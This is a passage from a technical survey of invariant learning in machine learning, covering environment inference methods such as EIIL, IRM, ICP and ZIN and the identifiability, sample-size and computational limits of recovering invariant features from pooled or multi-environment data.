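The proof rests on the fact that a joint distribution can be factorised in any order. In the simplest case it swaps the two sets of features:

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

Read from left to right, this generates data by drawing $X_s$ first, then a label that depends on $X_s$ and some noise, and finally $X_v$. In this model, the formerly spurious features cause the label. The proof covers only the pooled distribution, but varying the last step from one environment to the next gives a full set of alternative environments, as World B does.

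The pneumothorax films that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied pose the same problem. The pooled films and diagnoses fit a world in which the look of a collapsed lung is the stable sign and the use of chest drains varies with hospital practice, but they fit equally well a world in which drains are the stable sign and the look of the lung varies. A radiologist can easily choose between the two, but does so using medical knowledge rather than the pooled data.

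### The same data with opposite answers

Lin and colleagues turned the two worlds into image datasets. World A is Colored MNIST, a standard test for this kind of learning, in which handwritten digits are red or green. The digit's shape is invariant and matches the label 75% of the time. Its colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. World B is a new dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious.

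The team compared ERM with three other methods. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. The team gave IRM the true partition into environments, but gave environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) and learning from failure (LfF) only the pooled images and labels.

| Method | Partition given? | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
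|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

Without the partition, each method has almost the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected, because the pooled distributions are the same. EIIL evidently follows shape both times, and ERM and LfF follow colour both times. Any single rule computed from shape and colour has test accuracies on the two datasets that add up to at most 115%. IRM's add up to 151%, which is possible only because the partition led it to a different rule on each dataset.

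EIIL's success on Colored MNIST, where it slightly beat IRM, therefore cannot have come from the data alone. Some assumption inside the method must favour shape over colour.

### How environment inference chooses a split

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, describe EIIL as a sequence of three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
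2. Give every training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities until the frozen model violates invariance as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM, or a similar method, as if the inferred environments had been recorded.

The second step needs a measure of violation. The error of the frozen model in a tentative environment is

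$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi,q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i).$$

EIIL multiplies the model's output by a number $\bar w$, which starts at 1, and measures how steeply the error in each environment changes with $\bar w$. A steep slope means that stronger or weaker predictions would fit that environment better. The algorithm searches for the assignment $q$ of examples to environments that makes the slopes steepest.

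On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour because colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. Creager and colleagues prove that for such a model, one of the worst splits puts every image whose colour agrees with its label in one pile and the rest in another. Colour is then always right in the first pile and always wrong in the second, while shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both (0.6375/0.85 = 0.1125/0.15 = 0.75). An invariant learner therefore relies on shape instead of colour.

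Sorting the images by whether their shape agrees with the label works just as well, but makes colour look like the stable feature. Shape is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. The pooled data allow either split. EIIL splits by colour because its reference model relies on colour, and it does the same on MCOLOR, where colour is the feature it should have kept.

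So EIIL assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues say that their best split requires knowing that feature or having a model that extracts it. They also tested what happens when the assumption fails. In Colored MNIST, they varied how often shape disagreed with the label while keeping colour's average agreement with the label at 85%. When shape disagreed more than 20% of the time, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the true partition. When shape disagreed less than 10% of the time, the reference model relied on shape and EIIL failed, even though plain ERM did well. Replacing the reference model with a hand-coded colour detector made EIIL work at every rate of disagreement.

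The assumption often holds. In Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, most training images show a bird on its usual background. On the hardest group of test images, ERM was 60.3% accurate, EIIL 78.7%, and a method that was given the group labels 84.6%. EIIL worked better there with a reference model that was only partly trained, probably because networks learn background colour early. Using such a model adds a further assumption, that the features learned early are the spurious ones.

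### Other ways to find the spurious feature

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a case in which even recorded environments are too coarse. Photographs of cats and dogs come in two albums. In both, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. One photographer signed most of the cat pictures in the first album, and another signed most of them in the second. Comparing the albums reveals that the signature is spurious, but the background looks invariant. Separating the unusual pictures from the usual ones within each album would reveal that the background is spurious too.

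Finding such a split requires knowing which features vary, which itself requires a split. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and their method, heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), alternates between the two steps. HRM starts by treating all features as variable and clusters examples by how the label depends on them. It then learns which features predict the label stably across the clusters, treats only the remaining features as variable, and clusters again. Liu and colleagues assume that the relation between the label and the spurious features can change arbitrarily between environments. As Lin and colleagues observe, the method also needs the spurious features to differ more between clusters than the invariant ones do. In World B, the spurious feature's rate differs by 10 percentage points between the true environments, but the pooled table also allows a clustering in which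 the other feature's rate differs by far more.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) proposes LfF, a method that relies on the order in which networks learn. LfF trains two networks side by side. The first concentrates on examples that are already easy for it, so it relies heavily on whatever it learned first. The second gives more weight to examples that the first gets wrong. The method assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one.

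Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits in which colour and digit nearly always went together, then tested them on images in which the two were unrelated. A network that had to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one trained on images without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation did no harm, and the network scored 99.97%. LfF can help in the first case because colour is easier to learn than shape. But ease of learning depends on the network and the format of the images, and an easy feature may well be the one that stays reliable. LfF can also fail when the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST, colour was the spurious feature, and LfF still ended up relying on it.

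*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two classifiers, each on half the data. Each is also trained to imitate the other's confident mistakes on held-out examples, and the mistakes remaining after training define the environments. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends HRM to features that a neural network learns. Both methods can find useful splits when their assumptions about mistakes or variation hold, but by Theorem 1, neither can do so on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR from the pooled data alone.

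### The same result for graphs

In drug discovery, a model may have to predict a molecule's property from its graph of atoms and bonds. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) build artificial graphs from two pieces, one with an invariant relation to the label and one with a spurious relation. In their example, the invariant piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in each of two environments, while the spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After pooling, both pieces disagree with the label 20% of the time. Swapping their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged, so every algorithm that sees only the pooled data must fail for one of the two assignments of roles.

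Generating artificial environments does not solve this. Some methods split each graph into supposedly invariant and spurious pieces, then recombine pieces from different graphs. If a method has the two reversed, recombining them breaks the relation between the truly invariant piece and the label while preserving the spurious relation.

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions as the minimum for success. The first, variation sufficiency, requires the relation between the label and any spurious feature to differ between at least two training environments. The second, variation consistency, excludes environments in which the spurious and invariant features are equally informative about the label. These assumptions don't resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen and colleagues say they do. The spurious feature is more informative in both of World A's environments, and the invariant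 feature is more informative in both of World B's. Both worlds satisfy both assumptions, yet their pooled data are identical.

GALA trains an assistant model by ERM and separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. For each label, it then looks for the subgraph that best matches across the two groups. The theorem that guarantees success also requires that, given the label, the spurious subgraphs in the two groups carry no information about each other. The guarantee depends mostly on this condition, which requires the assistant's mistakes to separate the spurious subgraphs properly.

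GALA did well in practice. When the invariant piece agreed with the label 70% of the time and the spurious one 90%, its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM. Its accuracy stayed at about 84% in two datasets where the invariant piece was the stronger predictor. But no two of the four artificial datasets have the same two rates swapped between the invariant and spurious pieces, so the experiment lacks the comparison that exposed EIIL.

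### Disentangled representations and independent components

An older result of this kind concerns data with no labels. A disentangled representation describes an image by separate underlying factors, such as an object's position and colour, so that changing one factor changes only one number in the representation. For years, researchers tried to learn such representations from unlabelled images alone.

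Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose that two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both follow the standard normal distribution. Then

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and standard normal. Any program that draws images from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to draw the same images from $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, and the distribution of images stays the same. Yet changing $z_1$ now changes both new factors. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any number of independent factors greater than one, and not only for normal distributions, there are infinitely many such transformations that mix every factor with every other.

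They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the good models without the true factors.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the closely related problem of recovering independent signals from observed mixtures of them, like separating voices in a recording. If the mixing is linear, the signals are identifiable under mild conditions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the signals are generally not identifiable if the mixing can be nonlinear.

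Researchers have since found many conditions that restore identifiability. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) list observations over time, auxiliary variables, several views of the same scene, interventions and restrictions on the mixing. They also add new restrictions, one of which requires each factor to affect a separate set of pixels but does not require the factors to be statistically independent. Recorded environments can also restore identifiability. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of causal models, a base environment and two others are enough to identify the causal graph and the mixing function. All these results use information beyond the distribution of the observations.

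### Recording a time or a place

Lin and colleagues respond to their own theorem by adding an auxiliary variable, $Z$, such as the date or location of a photograph. Such a variable is often cheap to record, and it does not have to name the environments. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns each example to one of $K$ environments, possibly with fractional weights. It looks for the assignment under which the current features appear least invariant, and for features that predict well even under that assignment:

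$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ selects the features, $\omega$ is one classifier for all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. The bracket measures how much better $\omega_k$ does than $\omega$, and $\lambda$ weights this penalty. The idea resembles EIIL's, except that the split can depend only on $Z$.

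The method identifies the invariant features if $Z$ meets two conditions and some technical assumptions hold. Both conditions use the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$, which measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once $X$ is known.

- **Condition 1:** Once the invariant features are known, no split based on $Z$ gives further information about the label. In symbols, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
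- **Condition 2:** For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ changes its relation to the label. In symbols, for every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there are a function $\rho$ and a constant $C>0$ with $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$.

In World A, the true environment satisfies both conditions. Knowing the environment does not reduce the uncertainty about the label if $X_1$ is already known, but reduces it from 0.610 to 0.595 bits if $X_2$ is known instead.

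Both conditions are necessary for ZIN. If Condition 1 fails, some split makes an invariant feature look unstable, and the penalty can remove it. If Condition 2 fails, some spurious feature never incurs a penalty, and the method keeps it because it improves predictions. The second requirement still applies when environments are recorded. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the spurious relation is the same in every environment, even unlimited data can leave the invariant features unidentifiable.

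The inputs and labels cannot themselves serve as $Z$ in place of an extra record, because a split that can depend on the label could put all examples with $Y=1$ in one environment and all those with $Y=0$ in the other. The environment would then reveal the label, so $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho)$ would be 0. The invariant features normally leave some uncertainty about the label, so Condition 1 fails. EIIL allows splits of this kind because it gives each training example its own weight. Creager and colleagues found that one of the optimal splits for their method sorts examples by label among those to which the reference model gives similar scores. EIIL may still work, since its frozen reference model limits the search, but it has no general guarantee.

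Using the inputs alone as $Z$ is no safer, because they include spurious features that also carry information about the label. Lin and colleagues tested this with artificial data that had two position coordinates, called north–south and east–west here. The spurious relation changed along the north–south coordinate but not along the east–west one. The invariant feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, so a rule based on it alone could be at most 80% accurate. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.3% with both coordinates as $Z$, 77.2% with north–south alone, and 16.8% with east–west alone, which violates Condition 2. It was 26.0% with the inputs as $Z$ and 58.9% with the inputs and labels.

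### Does the auxiliary variable help on real data?

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict whether a person was smiling. Lin and colleagues chose the training images so that most women smiled and most men did not. ZIN did not receive the person's gender but could use one, four or seven other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses.

| Method | Information about environments | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
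|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | None | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN | 1 annotation | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN | 4 annotations | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN | 7 annotations | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM | Gender | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Using one annotation brought no improvement, while using seven closed most of the gap to IRM. This fits Condition 2, since more annotations offer more ways to separate men from women. Condition 1 is harder to believe here, because one of the seven annotations is "high cheekbones". Smiling lifts the cheeks, so this annotation is probably in part an effect of the label, and Lin and colleagues advise that $Z$ should not be a direct cause or effect of the label.

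In the land cover experiment, a poor choice of the auxiliary variable $Z$ lowered ZIN's score. The task was to identify types of vegetation and other cover from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as $Z$, but 62.5% with climate variables, which themselves help to predict the type of land. EIIL scored 64.8% without any auxiliary variable, and ERM scored 58.3%.

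A record that looks ideal, such as the hospital's name in the pneumonia data, can also violate Condition 1. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of films with pneumonia and 10% of films without it, at every hospital. A patient whose film has the shadow then has about a 9% chance of pneumonia at the NIH, where the pneumonia rate is 1.2%, and about an 81% chance at Mount Sinai, where the rate is 34.2%. The hospital's name therefore gives information about the label beyond what the shadow gives, and ZIN would treat the shadow as unstable. The problem comes from defining invariance through $P(Y\mid X)$ when the disease rate changes, which is a case of label shift.

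Chen and colleagues also object that suitable auxiliary variables are often unavailable or expensive for graph data, and that nobody can verify the conditions these variables must meet without making more assumptions.

### Environment inference since 2025

The more recent *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) describes the same circular problem as Liu and colleagues: finding spurious correlations requires environments, but choosing good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Its method creates environments by transforming the training data, such as by rotating images or changing how strongly colour correlates with the label. The method learns how often to use each transformation, but people choose the family of transformations beforehand, and that choice supplies the necessary information. Someone who includes colour, for example,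 already suspects that it may be unreliable. The guarantee covers mixtures of environments close to those the method has learned to generate, so it doesn't cover shifts that none of the transformations can produce.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether its constructed environments are usable by checking whether the environment is predictable from the inputs and related to the label only through the inputs. These checks are informative for a gas-sensor dataset, where the environments are recorded batches. For another dataset, the environments come from a statistical summary of the inputs. Because such a split is a function of the inputs, it should pass both checks more or less by construction, whether or not it matches any real difference in circumstances.

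*Meta-iLaD* (2026) proves a stronger positive result for time series from dynamic systems in which a hidden variable describes the environment behind each series. This variable is identifiable up to the order, scale and starting point of its coordinates, provided that the environments vary enough and the data follow the assumed type of model. Unlike single pooled examples, the observations are grouped into series, and all observations in a series are known to share one environment.

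Even a little grouping of this kind can distinguish World A from World B. Suppose the images come in pairs, both from the same unnamed environment. In World A, $X_2$ agrees with the label in both images with probability (0.80² + 0.90²)/2 = 0.725. In World B, its agreement rate is always 85%, so the probability is 0.85² = 0.7225. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take tens of thousands of pairs, but that is a problem of estimation, which more pairs can solve.

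## How much do recorded environments reveal?

Knowing each example's environment is enough to tell World A from World B, but only because the spurious feature relates to the label differently in the two environments. How much environments must differ, and in what ways, depends on the method and on what else its users assume.

### One spurious feature

Suppose that doctors want to predict how ill a patient is, $Y$, from the amount of bacteria in a sample, $X_1$, and the dose of a drug the patient received, $X_2$. Bacteria make patients ill. Sicker patients get larger doses, to a degree that depends on the hospital $e$:

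$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X_2=\mu_e\,Y+\eta.$$

All quantities are deviations from an average, and $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with variance 1 and normal distributions. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself, with a mean squared error of 1 at every hospital. The best prediction from both features is

$$\frac{X_1+\mu_e X_2}{1+\mu_e^2},\qquad\text{with a mean squared error of}\quad \frac{1}{1+\mu_e^2}.$$

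If $\mu_e=1$ at every recorded hospital, the best rule at all of them is $(X_1+X_2)/2$, with an error of 0.5. The dose then looks like an invariant feature, however many hospitals and patients the data include. At a new hospital that gives the drug mainly to milder cases, with $\mu_e=-1$, the same rule has an error of 3.5, while predicting the average for every patient would have an error of 2.

If the recorded hospitals instead have $\mu_e=1$ and $\mu_e=2$, the best rules are $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$ and $0.2X_1+0.4X_2$. The coefficients differ between the hospitals, which shows that the dose is spurious.

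### Invariant causal prediction

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this comparison into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. In its linear form it has three steps:

1. For every set of features, including the empty set, test whether one linear rule fits the label in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
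2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Output the features that belong to all the sets kept.

The procedure assumes that some set $S^*$ has this stable relation to the label. The direct causes of the label form such a set, provided that no environment changes how they produce it. We do not need to know which other variables the environments affect.

With a test at the 5% level, ICP wrongly rejects $S^*$ at most 5% of the time. Its output is the intersection of the sets it keeps, so whenever it keeps $S^*$, the output contains only features in $S^*$. This happens with probability at least 95% for any collection of environments that satisfies the assumption, but the output may be empty. With unlimited data from a single environment, the output is always empty.

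Applying the steps to two hospitals, with unlimited data, gives these results:

| What differs between the hospitals | Sets that pass the test | ICP's output | Passing set with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty set, {X₁}, {X₂}, {X₁, X₂} | Nothing | {X₁, X₂} |
| Patients (the variance of X₁ is 1 and 4) | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | {X₁, X₂} |
| Dosing (μ is 1 and 2) | Empty set, {X₁} | Nothing | {X₁} |
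| Patients and dosing | {X₁} | X₁ | {X₁} |

When only the patients differ, the set containing $X_1$ and the dose passes, so anyone looking for the most accurate stable rule would use the dose. ICP avoids that mistake by taking the intersection of all the sets that pass. When only the dosing differs, ICP is too cautious. Illness has the same distribution at both hospitals, so even the empty set passes and ICP returns no variables, although the data already show that the dose is an unstable predictor.

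Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes in a linear Gaussian model if the environments differ enough. For example, the environments are sufficient if each feature has one in which someone fixes that feature alone at a value other than its mean. Two environments can also be enough if the noise in all the features changes by random amounts at once. Interventions on effects of the label, such as the dose, only rule those effects out as causes. Merging environments gives the test more data but can only shrink the set of causes that ICP can identify.

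*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives sufficient conditions that closely match the table. Omitting invariant features must change something, which here means that the mean or variance of $X_1$ differs between hospitals. Adding spurious features must also change something, which here requires $\mu_e^2$ divided by the noise variance of the dose to differ between hospitals. The conditions also exclude cases where spurious features exactly compensate for an omitted invariant one.

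Their method compares two explanations of each feature. Either the feature has one coefficient shared by all environments, or it responds to the label with a separate coefficient in each. The prior distribution favours the shared coefficient because it is simpler. In a standardised case with even prior odds and a prior variance of 100 for every coefficient, I get a factor of 10 in its favour with two environments and 10,000 with five. Enough data from sufficiently different environments overcome this preference, but when the data don't settle a feature's role, the result depends on the prior.

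### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP chooses among recorded variables. That suits a table of blood tests better than an image, in which no single pixel is a cause of anything. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead learns features on which one classifier is best in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a search for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $w$ that uses it:

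$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every recorded } e.$$

Since this is hard to solve, the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ multiplies its output. The penalty uses the same slopes as EIIL, but IRM makes them small, while EIIL makes them large.

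Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) assumes that all environments, including future ones, share a causal model in which the average label given its direct causes never changes. The amount of noise in the label may change, which invariant causal prediction (ICP) does not allow. Under IRM's assumption, a rule based on the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error over all possible environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimising the error in the worst recorded environment amounts to reweighting the recorded environments, so the resulting rule can still rely on a spurious feature.

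Because IRM can combine features, it can also find combinations that look invariant by accident. One example is the rule $(X_2-X_1)/2$ at the two hospitals with $\mu_e=1$ and $\mu_e=2$. No other multiple of $X_2-X_1$ predicts better at either hospital, so the rule satisfies IRM's constraint. Its errors are 1.5 and 0.5, which average to 1, the same as for the correct rule $X_1$, so IRM's objective does not favor either rule. At a hospital with $\mu_e=-1$, the accidental rule has an error of 6.5. ICP would reject it because its errors differ in size between the two original hospitals. With a third hospital at $\mu_e=3$, the rule would also violate IRM's constraint, since the best multiple there is 0.36 instead of 0.5.

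Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear problems, invariance across the recorded environments extends to all environments if more than $d-r+d/r$ environments are recorded and they differ sufficiently. $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $r$ is the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent combinations of inputs it keeps. In the hospital example, $d=2$ and $r=1$, so the theorem requires more than three hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues call this count pessimistic, since two environments often sufficed in their experiments. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations.

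### Several spurious features

Now suppose that there are $p$ spurious features, each with its own strength, so that $\mu_e$ is a list of $p$ numbers. Any weighted sum of these features, with weights $u$, is itself a feature:

$$u^\top X_{\text{sp}}=(u^\top\mu_e)\,Y+\text{noise}.$$

If $u^\top\mu_e$ is the same in every recorded environment, this sum has the same relation to the label everywhere and looks invariant. To expose every possible sum, the environments must leave no weights $u$, other than zero, for which

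$$u^\top(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})=0\quad\text{for all pairs } e,e'.$$

The differences $\mu_e-\mu_{e'}$ must therefore span all $p$ dimensions. With $m$ environments, every such difference is a linear combination of $\mu_2-\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m-\mu_1$, so the differences span at most $m-1$ dimensions, and exposing all the sums takes at least $p+1$ environments.

For example, suppose the two spurious features are the dose and the number of nurse visits, with strengths (1, 2) at one hospital and (2, 1) at another. The strengths total 3 at both hospitals, so the sum of the two features looks invariant. A hundred more hospitals whose strengths also total 3 would not reveal that the sum is spurious, but a single hospital with strengths (2, 2) would.

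Zhou and colleagues study this model for $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant. They prove that the invariant dimensions are identifiable, apart from exceptional coincidences, if the matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top$$

has full rank $d-k$. This requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. Fewer can be enough if something else restricts the candidates. ICP, for instance, tests sets of recorded columns and not arbitrary sums, and for it the hospitals with strengths (1, 2) and (2, 1) already expose both the dose and the nurse visits. An image has no such natural columns.

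The same threshold appears in classification. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) considers a label of +1 or −1, with invariant and spurious features normally distributed around means that depend on the label. Only the spurious means and variances change between environments. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and the environments outnumber the $d_e$ spurious dimensions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor under mild conditions. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, and linearly independent spurious means, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. IRM then selects the wrong predictor even with unlimited data from each environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real, high-dimensional data to have far more spurious dimensions than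 environments.

### When a few environments are enough

The linear count depends on assumptions about how environments differ, and other assumptions give a much smaller count. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) lets the spurious features vary in more ways by including an independent random component in their covariances in each environment. The invariant features keep the same distribution given the label.

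Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups. In the first group, it finds the largest collection of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across the group's environments, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining combinations with a new group. A spurious combination that matches in one group by chance will probably not match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$, the number of spurious dimensions. If each round removed half, ten rounds would reduce 1,000 dimensions to about one.

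Chen and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM can still fail in this setting with $d_s$ environments or fewer, so needing fewer environments depends on the algorithm as well as on the assumption. The algorithm also has to know the number of invariant dimensions. The random component matters too, and hospitals that copied one another's habits would not supply it.

### Nonlinear features

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that counting dimensions gives no protection when features are nonlinear, as those learned by neural networks are. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an input's spurious features resemble those of a recorded environment. For all other inputs, it uses all features, as ERM would.

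This predictor very nearly satisfies IRM's penalised objective. With 200 spurious dimensions, one version differs from the best invariant predictor on at most about one training example in 70 billion. But in a new environment far enough from all the recorded ones, nearly every input is unlike the training data, so the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the spurious relation has also reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong about 97% of the time.

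The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. An unlimited sample would also reveal the predictor's rare deviations, because normal distributions give some probability to every region. In that respect the problem is one of estimation, though it would become one of identification if the recorded environments never produced the unfamiliar values. A guarantee is possible if the training environments roughly cover the range of future environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do about as well as IRM.

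### How different the environments are

Environments that differ only slightly can identify the invariant features in principle and still require enormous samples. Zhou and colleagues measure the difference with a separation parameter, γ. For each value of the invariant features, they take the largest gap between any two environments in the average value of a spurious feature. They then square these gaps, average them and take the square root. In the hospital example with one spurious feature, the average dose given $X_1$ is $\mu_eX_1$, so for two hospitals

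$$\gamma=|\mu_1-\mu_2|.$$

If γ = 0 in their linear model, where environments differ only in $\mu_e$, every environment has the same joint distribution, which is why the invariant features are then unidentifiable. If γ is positive, the critical number of samples per environment is

$$n^*\ \propto\ \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments. Well below $n^*$, every estimator has a large error in the worst case. Well above it, some estimator has an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Hospitals with $\mu_e$ of 1 and 1.1 thus require about a hundred times as many patients as hospitals with 1 and 2.

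This scaling holds for linear Gaussian data under regularity conditions, and only if the environments differ by a comparable amount in every spurious direction. A large γ does not ensure this, because γ depends on the most variable feature. For the two hospitals with strengths (1, 2) and (2, 1), γ is 1, yet the sum of the features has strength 3 in both.

In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the features a method selected were truly invariant. Their standard set-up has 20 features, of which four are invariant, so a random choice would score 20%. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share from 20% to 100%, and raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The standard set-up has only four environments, while the rank condition would need 17. Selecting whole features is easier than ruling out every weighted sum of them.

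Under the formula for $n^*$, a large number of environments can make up for very small samples from each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds a limit to this trade-off in its own setting, where adding environments reduces the sample required from each, but never below a fixed minimum.

### When the search takes too long

ICP may have to test every set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion sets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that no algorithm can solve this kind of problem in polynomial time in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. In their version, the algorithm is given the exact variances and covariances of all variables in two environments, so it has nothing to estimate, and it only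 has to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both.

This problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. It stays NP-hard even if the invariant features are identifiable. The extra difficulty comes from the search for invariance, since finding the most accurate linear rule from the same numbers takes only routine matrix algebra.

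Zhou and colleagues give a different argument for a computational barrier, based on a stronger hypothesis. They assume that in some prediction problems, a few features among many determine the label's distribution, and exhaustive search can find these features from a moderate sample but no fast algorithm can. They then add one spurious feature, $\mu_eY$ plus noise, to such a problem. Any fast algorithm that recovered the invariant direction would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the hypothesis.

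The hypothesis resembles known hardness results based on the planted clique problem, in which one must find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from those results. The hidden features would be just as hard to find if there were no spurious feature, so we learn less about invariance from this argument than from the theorem by Gu and colleagues.

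Both results concern the worst case. Zhou and colleagues list easier cases, such as data in which the correlation with the label visibly changes for every spurious feature but stays the same for the invariant ones. Gu and colleagues propose penalizing features in proportion to how much they change the predictions across environments. This method recovers the invariant rule with a practical amount of computation if the relations among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure.

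### What invariance gives up

An invariant rule can be less accurate than an ordinary one in environments like those already recorded. In the hospital example, a new hospital might have $\mu_e=1.5$, halfway between the recorded values of 1 and 2. The rule $(X_1+X_2)/2$ then has an error of 0.375, while the invariant rule still has an error of 1. Discarding the dose improves accuracy only if future dosing might be very different from the recorded dosing.

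Adding environments makes this drawback worse or leaves it unchanged, because a feature has to be invariant across all of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes how the space of invariant features shrinks as the number of environments grows, which can remove information that is useful in many of them. Gu and colleagues use their penalty to choose a compromise between the most accurate rule and the invariant one. The right compromise depends on the target distribution, which the recorded environments do not determine.

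Austin Goddard and Yu Xiang weaken the requirement in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. They let the relation between features and label change, provided that it has the form

$$P(Y^e=y\mid X^e_S=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi^e(x)\big),$$

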